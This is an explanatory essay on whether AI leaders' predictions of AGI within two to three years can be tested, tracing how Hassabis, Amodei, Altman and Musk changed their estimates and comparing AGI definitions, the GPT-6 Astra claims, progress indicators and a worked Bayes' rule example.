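# Can Predictions of AGI Within Two to Three Years Be Tested Against Observable Progress?

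## What AI company leaders have predicted

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told WSJ Magazine that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ, and Hassabis uses a demanding one that requires the full cognitive range of the human brain. Researchers call a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level a timeline. The window of his forecast, meaning the period in which he expects AGI to arrive, runs from October 2028 to October 2029.

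Other heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, have made similar predictions. Investors and governments listen to these executives, who see the newest systems first and also sell them. Each has often committed to less than the headlines suggest.

### How Hassabis's estimate moved during 2026

The October figure of two to three years is in the interviewer's words, not a direct quotation, in the magazine's profile, which ran in India as Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The words in quotation marks are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Within days, other coverage made the prediction more definite. The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, presented the range as a direct quotation stating that AGI will arrive, and added that a rival's AGI had already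 come the month before. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gave only the early end of the range.

Press accounts also disagree about what Hassabis predicted before. The profile gives his estimate from "earlier this year" as three to five years. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) called the trajectory of his forecasts disputed, noting that other outlets had reported longer timelines. The interviews themselves resolve most of the disagreement.

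At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026) that AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036 (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He thought the field probably still needed one or two big breakthroughs. In a spring interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Asked whether his view had changed over time, he said "Not really," explaining that in 2010 he and his co-founder Shane Legg had estimated it would take about twenty years.

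By May 2026 he was naming a year. In a conversation at Stanford, he put AGI at 2030, "plus or minus a year". McDowell (2026) published the transcript on 18 June, but the talk took place in May, in the week of Google's developer conference. Speaking to the press after the conference, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In May 2026, the years 2029 to 2031 were roughly three to five years away, which matches the earlier figure in the October profile. The accounts conflict mainly because each uses a different month's estimate as his previous view.

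Between January and October, he moved the start of his predicted window a little over two years earlier and the end more than six years earlier, leaving a window one year wide. That is strikingly narrow for someone who complained at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain", though he may have meant it as a rough central guess and not as outer limits.

The reasons Hassabis gave in May were that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps using software tools) had become useful in people's work, and that several things he had thought were further away were coming together. He did not say the missing breakthroughs had arrived, and Tom's Guide notes that as late as April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) compared the January and Stanford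 estimates and sided with the January one, for the reasons Hassabis had given at the time.

### Amodei, Altman and Musk

Amodei's best-known forecast dates from Davos in January 2025. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* quotes him as "relatively confident" that the next two or three years would bring models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything". That puts the deadline between January 2027 and January 2028, and the earlier date is now weeks away. Read literally, however, the forecast is that the models will appear by the deadline and then improve gradually, with no date for the end of that process. In a longer passage that Windows Central quotes, he said he did not know whether it would be 2027 and found a longer wait plausible, but not "a whole bunch longer". January 2028 is a fair due date on an ordinary reading, though Amodei left himself room to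 dispute it.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he had distanced himself from. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at once. He thought it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but also that it could be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported that he had written that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", which turned his earliest date into a deadline. Soon afterwards, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he put the chance of reaching this level within ten years at 90% and said that one to three years might be enough, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026).

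Altman has been less specific. In early 2025 he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but gave no date. Around the same time he reportedly told Donald Trump, who was about to take office, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term. In February 2026, NDTV paraphrased him as saying that AI could reach superintelligence "or true AGI-level capabilities" within two years. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds what any human can do, so the paraphrase combines two quite different claims.

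Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would "probably" come the next year or within two years, a period that ends this month. In May 2026 NDTV repeated the quotation as his current view and summarised it as "possibly within the next two years", so a reader would have taken the deadline to be 2028. Because relative dates can be misread this way, the table below converts each claim to calendar dates.

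| Who and when | Wording | What would arrive | Probability stated | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest human | None | 2025–2026 | NDTV |
| Altman, January 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI as "traditionally understood" | None | None | Axios |
| Altman, January 2025 | Reported promise to Trump, no direct quotation | AGI | None | By January 2029 | Axios |
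| Amodei, January 2025 | "Over the next two or three years, I am relatively confident" | Models better than people at almost everything | None | January 2027–January 2028 | Axios |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | "I think we're five to ten years away from that" | All human cognitive capabilities, plus physical skill | None | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | None | January 2027–January 2028 at the earliest, no end date | Amodei |
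| Amodei, February 2026 | Ten years; perhaps one to three (from a Spanish report) | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre, his short name for powerful AI | 90%, for ten years | By February 2036; perhaps 2027–2029 | Infobae |
| Altman, February 2026 | Within two years (paraphrase) | Superintelligence or AGI | None | By February 2028 | NDTV |
| Hassabis, spring 2026 | "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | All human cognitive capabilities | None | By spring 2031 | Versolexis |
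| Hassabis, May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | AGI | None | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | "Now he expects AGI within two to three years" (interviewer's words) | The full cognitive range of the human brain | None | October 2028–October 2029 | Mint |

Only some of these statements are forecasts that could be proved wrong by a certain date. Hassabis's four statements are, as are Musk's and Amodei's from January 2025. Altman's reported promise to Trump reads more like a company goal. Amodei's "as little as" gives the earliest plausible date, so a later arrival would not contradict it. Hassabis's estimate of twenty years from 2010 was partly a forecast and partly a goal, since it extrapolated from trends in computing and was also his company's founding plan.

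The only percentage in the table is for a ten-year window. In June 2025, Hassabis also gave perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. He gave no probability for the much shorter window of October 2026, which matters for judging him later. If AGI has not arrived by November 2029, he was badly wrong if he meant 90%, but if he meant 40%, he already thought a miss was more likely. He told Stebbings that he has a probability distribution over the dates, so he presumably has a number for this window.

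### What leaders gain from short timelines

The obvious gain for company leaders from predicting fast progress is money. Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* reports that Anthropic was negotiating a $2 billion funding round at a $60 billion valuation when Amodei made his January 2025 forecast. In September 2026, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* set the leaders' warnings about fast progress beside Anthropic's draft filing for a stock-market listing and a $20 billion fundraising round at xAI. Hassabis, himself an AI company leader, wondered at Stanford about "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things".

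Short timelines probably help with hiring too, since ambitious researchers have more reason to join a lab that expects to build AGI soon. Talent is expensive, and Hassabis joked to the students that DeepMind's first couple of million dollars would not pay for an intern today.

Political attention is another possible motive, and Hassabis has been unusually open about it. In May he told Google's conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", using "singularity" to mean the new era that AGI would open. He later admitted to Axios that such terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he chose them partly to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July he proposed an American standards body for advanced AI, to be running within months if possible,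 and said that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He admitted only to choosing words for their effect, not dates, but someone who does that might also lean towards the near end of a range.

Axios observed in early 2025 that the vague phrase "a few years" is close enough to tantalise but far enough off that most people will have forgotten the promise when it falls due. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported that Hassabis was already using the phrase in May 2023.

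These incentives are a reason to discount what leaders say somewhat, but they do not all favor the same claims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that talking about AI's risks gets Anthropic accused of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. In January, Hassabis rejected Altman's suggestion that the field had more or less passed AGI already, even though Google had many products to promote. He did not want AGI to become "a marketing term for commercial gain". Incentives also explain the level of a forecast better than a change in it. Google wanted investment, staff and influence with governments in January as much as in October, yet Hassabis's estimate moved by years in between.

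### What leaders know that outsiders do not

An AI laboratory's leaders see unreleased models, training results, failed research and orders for computing power. This information has sometimes led them to view progress differently from outsiders. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's staff were puzzled when outsiders wondered in early 2025 whether progress was slowing, because they had seen steady improvement internally.

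Amodei gave a more technical example, about reinforcement learning, in his February 2026 interview. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for this stage, meaning a regular relation between training effort and performance. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees one. He said performance is log-linear in training time, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score, and that this holds on a wide variety of tasks beyond the mathematics contests for which other companies had published results. Anyone with those curves can extrapolate them, but outsiders have to take Amodei's word that they exist.

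The advantage has limits. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the public can use nearly what the leading laboratories have "with a delay of just a few months". A head start of months helps little in predicting progress two or three years ahead, though knowledge of unpublished methods and of future computing power should be useful over a somewhat longer period.

AI company leaders disagree about timing even when each can see the private results of a leading laboratory. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, while Hassabis put AGI at five to ten. But they were predicting different things. Amodei was describing a system with no body that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields. Hassabis's definition required physical skill and every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics. Nobody can tell from the dates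 alone how much of the gap came from a disagreement about the pace of AI.

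## Why defining AGI and forecasting it are separate problems

Defining AGI means deciding what would count as AGI, and forecasting it means estimating when it will arrive. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus made a bet based on a shared definition. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected fast progress, and Marcus doubted it. They drew up ten tasks and agreed that AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage staked ten times as much as Marcus that AI would manage eight by the end of 2027, which at face value means he thought it at least 91% likely.

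Two senior people at Google, by contrast, date AGI differently even though they could agree on what any particular model can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president there, dates AGI to the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Hassabis puts AGI in 2028 or 2029.

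People also use "AGI" for different stages of the same process. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. But better definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different timelines even when they use the same definition.

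### What would satisfy each definition

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has collected some of the competing definitions of AGI. The table lists five influential definitions and the evidence that would satisfy each.

| Whose definition | What counts as AGI | What someone would have to observe | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | AI doing better than workers, without supervision, across more than half of paid work | Whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours or wages |
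| Demis Hassabis | All the cognitive capabilities that humans have | No human mental ability missing, including scientific originality | Which abilities to list, and who judges originality |
| François Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills outside the training data | AI picking up unfamiliar tasks with about as little practice as people need | How efficient is efficient enough |
| Google DeepMind | A scale of six levels, from no AI to superhuman | Performance at a given level over a wide range of non-physical tasks | Which tasks, how many, and which people to compare with |
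| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A full score in ten areas of cognition | How to weight the areas, and whether developers can game the tests |

OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI. Its 2018 Charter gives one, but elsewhere the company describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a third, systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Profit can be checked, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Marcus points out in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI.

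Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for the originality he requires of AGI. A developer would train an AI only on what people knew in about 1911, then see whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The test has an unusually clear pass mark but would be awkward to run. Current models' training data includes material on relativity, so the developer would have to train a new model on old texts alone. If that model failed, the cause might be too little text rather than a lack of originality.

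His definition may also have changed. In January 2026 he included physical skill, while the October profile mentions only the cognitive range of the human brain. If he has dropped physical skill, some of the change in his dates came from an easier target rather than faster progress. Others dropped it long ago. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI lost their connection to the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

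Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, focuses on how a system gains a skill. With enough training data, a developer can make a system good at almost any single task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* reports that he therefore scorns definitions based on automating routine work, which he thinks describe an assembly line.

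In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed defining AGI by levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The researchers rated ChatGPT "Emerging", so on their scale a weak form of AGI already existed in 2023. However, as Scientific American notes, they did not specify the tasks or how to establish the human baseline, and without those nobody can tell when a system reaches the next level.

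In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and more than thirty co-authors, including Marcus, came closest to providing a way to measure AGI. They took ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and adapted established psychological tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A straight line through those scores, plotted by release date (March 2023 and August 2025), would reach 100% early in 2029, inside Hassabis's window. But two scores make a weak trend, and some of the remaining gains may be hard to achieve. The ten areas count equally, so a system that couldn't store any long-term memories could still score 90%, and long-term memory was one of the worst deficits they found.

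### The declarations of September 2026

Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Altman called AGI "at best" a "very poorly defined term" on the Sources podcast (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took him to be treating AGI as a marketing term.

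Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, a formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments. The companies removed that condition in April 2026, so by September Brockman could welcome "the AGI era" without affecting the payments.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" but did not define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

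Huang has defined AGI in two incompatible ways. In 2023 he described it as software that could do reasonably well on tests approximating normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years, according to HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. By then he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. His 2023 forecast runs until the end of 2028 and should be judged by his 2023 definition.

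Marcus answered Huang the same day. Business Today quotes him as calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He compared Astra with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage and thought it might complete one or two. On launch day, Marcus (2026) had written in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. When Brockman reshared Huang's post, he made his own claim less specific by saying that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

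The consultancy Forrester disagreed with Marcus. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it applied a definition it had published in August 2025, under which AGI arrives in four stages, and concluded that Astra had reached the lowest. It also objected that several of Marcus's ten tasks describe superintelligence.

That complaint has some merit. Four of the tasks are at the limit of human ability: writing prize-calibre books, writing prize-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A system that did all six easier tasks would still have to do two of these four to pass. Even if it could translate the proofs, the task that best suits today's AI, it would also have to match a prizewinning writer or scientist. Very few people would pass. Forrester's own bar is too low, since its first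 stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence.

A month later Hassabis, who had seen Astra's results along with everybody else, still expected AGI in two to three years.

### Astra under each definition

Astra falls short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter on the evidence published at the launch. OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, its own test of tasks from 44 occupations. It reported that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of multi-step business workflows, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a version of GDPval run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. No benchmark covers whole jobs over months, so a system could in principle meet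 the Charter's definition before anyone had shown that it did, but Brockman did not argue this.

The best evidence for AGI under Hassabis's definition comes from mathematics. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that this model was more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used to formalise and verify the proof. A result that several systems produce together does not show what any one of them can do alone. The Einstein test also requires a new theory, whereas mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely. Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked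 a creative spark.

Astra comes closer to meeting Chollet's definition than any of the other four, except for the lowest level of DeepMind's. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which test learning in unfamiliar settings, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. But Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the test, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When the foundation launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Forrester adds that whatever Astra learns in a session disappears when the session ends.

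This forgetting matters even more for the scored definition, because a system without working long-term memory cannot get a full score, however well it does elsewhere. On DeepMind's ladder, Astra easily qualifies as "Emerging", but how much higher it ranks depends on the mix of tasks. An evaluator who chose mostly mathematics would rank it far higher than one who chose mostly office work.

### Jagged capability and the "fuzzy cloud"

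The verdicts differ so much because AI capability is jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Toner argues that this has ruined AGI as a shared term. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. With jagged progress, AI can satisfy an easy definition years before it satisfies a hard one.

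She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Twenty years ago, every AI system was built for a single job, such as reading postcodes, and AGI was so distant that a vague idea of it was enough for discussion. She thinks today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. One person may now use the term to mean a chatbot with a few software tools, while another may mean an AI that could run civilisation without people.

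Toner would rather forecasters named the change they care about. Her examples include full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Each could arrive without the others, so a forecaster who followed her advice would have to give several dates, whereas Hassabis gives one.

Sarma and colleagues accept that capability is jagged but reply that one kind of definition still works. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, then jaggedness only shows that AI has not yet passed the human baseline everywhere, and it does not change the threshold. They concede that jaggedness makes it hard to judge how far AI is from that threshold. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be nearly there or very far away, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

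The reply is correct, but it works only for definitions that require a system to do all of the work in question, not most of it. Sarma and colleagues themselves define AGI primarily as doing most economically valuable work, so whether a jagged system qualifies depends on how one counts the work. Under an "all" definition, one clear failure is enough to refute a premature announcement of AGI, but a true announcement would be slow to confirm because no finite set of tests can show that the system has no failures left.

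### How wording moves a forecast by decades

How AGI is defined can strongly affect when experts expect it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when various milestones would arrive. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Taken literally, the two milestones should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation. The 69-year gap probably arises because people imagine different things when they think about jobs and tasks, and Sarma and colleagues list it as an example of a framing effect. They also attribute part of the gap to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires on top of capability. But Grace and colleagues asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and told respondents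 to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Even specialists use the same technical term with different meanings. The survey's name for the earlier milestone is "high-level machine intelligence". But Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used that term in an older survey for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task.

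These researchers' median moved by more than twenty times the length of Hassabis's two-to-three-year forecast when the wording of the question changed from tasks to occupations. His date can be meaningfully compared with a survey median only if both refer to the same event.

### Which definitions let a forecast fail

A forecast can be proved wrong by its deadline only if its author has written down what would count as success. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) warns that underspecified goals lead to claims that nobody can refute. For example, Huang named no test in his post that Astra could have failed, so no later result can show that he was wrong.

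A vague definition of AGI helps people on both sides of the debate. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse those who announce AGI of weakening the term, which originally meant flexible competence in new situations rather than high scores on fixed tests. Forrester accuses the sceptics of raising the standard towards superintelligence. Each complaint is fair against some people, and writing down what counts as AGI before the result is known would remedy both.

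The Marcus–Brundage bet goes furthest in this direction. It has a deadline, a threshold and a panel of judges whom both men must accept. It also sets a rough limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that nobody can win with a system built for a single task at huge expense. Even so, the pair had to rewrite the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, and the revised version requires success on 20 papers out of 20. The judges will still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.

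A forecast that uses the scored definition from Hendrycks and colleagues could also be proved wrong, provided the forecaster names the version of the tests and the score required. Marcus hopes researchers will keep replacing the tests with better ones, which is sensible science but would change the meaning of any forecast that did not specify a version. A forecaster who uses DeepMind's ladder has to specify a rung, a list of tasks and a human comparison group. OpenAI's Charter could become a fair test if the company said how it measures "most" and published the results. Under the current wording, OpenAI can choose the measure after seeing what its model can do. Chollet's definition has no pass mark, and his foundation has already declined to treat a near-perfect score on its own test as one.

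A precise definition makes a forecast easier to judge, as two predictions for 2025 illustrate. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, defined as an algorithm able to prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks each step) as competently as he could. Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rated Taelin's forecast "False" and Musk's "Mostly false", with a note that jagged capabilities made Musk's difficult to evaluate.

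Hassabis's definition is vaguer than Taelin's but much stricter than Brockman's. It requires every human cognitive ability, so his forecast will have failed if the best AI system at the end of October 2029 has even one obvious gap, such as being unable to remember last week's work. He could avoid that conclusion only by changing his definition.

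## Which markers to watch, and how they bear on a forecast

Hassabis's October forecast cannot be proved wrong until November 2029. Anyone who has to plan around it needs evidence sooner, and markers can provide some. A marker is something observable before the deadline that is more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. People who want to retire the term AGI have suggested many things to watch instead, though most were not trying to test a forecast.

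### What people would track instead of AGI

Some would track what the strongest AI systems can do in tests. *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *Obsolete*, sets aside debates about whether machines really think and asks, "What can AI actually do? And how quickly is that changing?" The book replaces AGI with an "Obsoleting Machine", a system that could join a team indefinitely and do a job from end to end. A system that automates 99.9% of a process may still be far from that goal, because a person still has to do the rest.

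Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, prefers to measure usefulness, meaning how much AI improves the quantity or quality of real work. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right* reports that he called AGI milestones "kind of senseless at this point" on an earnings call. He would ask whether AI is "doing productive and useful work" and "generating profitable tokens", the fragments of text that a model processes. TechRadar's columnist objects that scams are profitable too, and that replacing staff with an AI that is 30% as good at 10% of the price is profitable for a while. Revenue from AI can therefore grow even if the work doesn't improve.

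Integration is how far organisations and the economy rely on AI. The Chinese essayist 小兔子斯嘉丽 (2026), writing on the business site Huxiu, argues that integration may matter before AI passes any agreed threshold. Companies that redesign their processes around AI and cut spare staff gradually lose the old skills, until they can no longer operate normally without AI. An observer could check for this by asking what a firm could still do if it switched off its AI for a week.

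In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of conference slides, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan arranges similar ideas in four successive stages: new methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation. Language models belong to the first stage, AI code editors to the second, and people building simple apps for themselves to the third. Roughly, power comes first in this sequence, usefulness depends on the products, and integration comes last. Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful.

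Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more radical argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The builders of the atomic bomb could see at once that it worked, and it soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither from AGI. They argue that people care about AGI because of its effects, which depend on products, laws and working habits that take decades to develop. Nobody can tell on the day a system is released whether it will transform the economy, so the label is only meaningful in retrospect. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans.

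Their case depends heavily on slow adoption, but Hassabis's date could be correct even if adoption is slow, because he is predicting that a system will exist and they are mostly arguing about what happens afterwards. They also say they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early-warning systems for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" for the capacity to solve specified tasks, which is close to power as defined above. They use "power" for the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people allow a system to do. They criticize Amodei's definition of powerful AI for mixing the two, since proving theorems is a capability but ordering materials and directing experiments require permission. A forecast that uses his definition could therefore fail because companies denied a sufficiently capable system the access it needed.

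### Milestones and indicators

Toner would replace AGI with milestones chosen for their consequences. She thinks fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment, and self-sufficient AI could dispense with humans. She also lists AI that deserves moral consideration, which would change how people ought to treat it. That last milestone would be hard to use as a marker because there is no agreed way to observe it. Automated research is easier to observe, but mostly for people inside the laboratories.

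For a general audience, she suggests more vivid signs, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She trusts these more than economic statistics because some of the people who have thought hardest about the subject expect huge changes that those statistics may not capture. But these signs would probably appear after AGI, so they cannot help test in 2027 a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2028.

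Sarma and colleagues offer a list of indicators better suited to tracking progress as it happens. They tie each indicator to a question that forecasters disagree about.

| Area | What to monitor | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorising cannot solve | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| AI research by AI | Share of research tasks largely automated; AI's part in new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
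| Economic utility | Productivity at different skill levels, adoption beyond pilots, national statistics | How long economic change lags behind capability |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with it | Whether returns diminish at very large scale |
| Sensitive capabilities | Government-relevant tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations or only describe them |

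They caution against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached hundreds of millions of consumers, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

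Yet the same authors recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment", such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think either would require planners who assumed a long wait for AGI to revise that assumption. The two recommendations are compatible, because a planner can commit to reconsidering a belief without committing to a particular policy.

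None of these measures gives a date for AGI. A report that AI doubled output in some occupation describes the present and is consistent with AGI arriving in 2028 or 2048. Extrapolating the trend to a date still requires deciding what level counts as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related complaint that definitions based on economic impact give no way to anticipate how a slow process of adoption will end.

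The objection is right that measurements alone have no bearing on a predicted date. They become relevant when a forecaster states what should have happened by some earlier date if the forecast is on course. Dropping the term AGI altogether would also make it too easy for its promoters to escape scrutiny, and those who have already given dates should still be held to them. Gizmodo reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful" term in August 2025, and interpreted this as part of an industry-wide retreat from a promise.

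### How a marker changes a probability

Bayes' rule gives how much a marker should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and picks a marker due by the end of 2027. She thinks the marker has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance if it won't.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures that match her beliefs. AGI arrives on time in 300 of them, and the marker appears in 80% of those, which is 240. In the other 700 the marker appears in 40%, which is 280. So 520 futures contain the marker, and AGI arrives on time in 240 of them:

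0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 46%

If the due date passes without the marker appearing, 480 futures remain. AGI arrives on time in 60 of them, so her estimate should fall to 12.5%.

The sum is quicker with odds. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. The marker is twice as likely to appear if the forecast is right, so its appearance doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. Its absence is one third as likely if the forecast is right (20% against 60%), so its absence cuts the odds to 1 to 7, or 12.5%. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios.

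The two possible updated estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 30%, the original estimate. A forecaster therefore cannot expect a marker to raise her estimate on average. If she would count its appearance as support but ignore its absence, she isn't using it to test her forecast.

The usefulness of a marker depends on the difference between the two probabilities, as these invented examples show.

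| Kind of marker | Chance if AGI comes by end of 2028 | Chance if it does not | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Equally likely either way | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Nearly essential for AGI | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Rare but revealing | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

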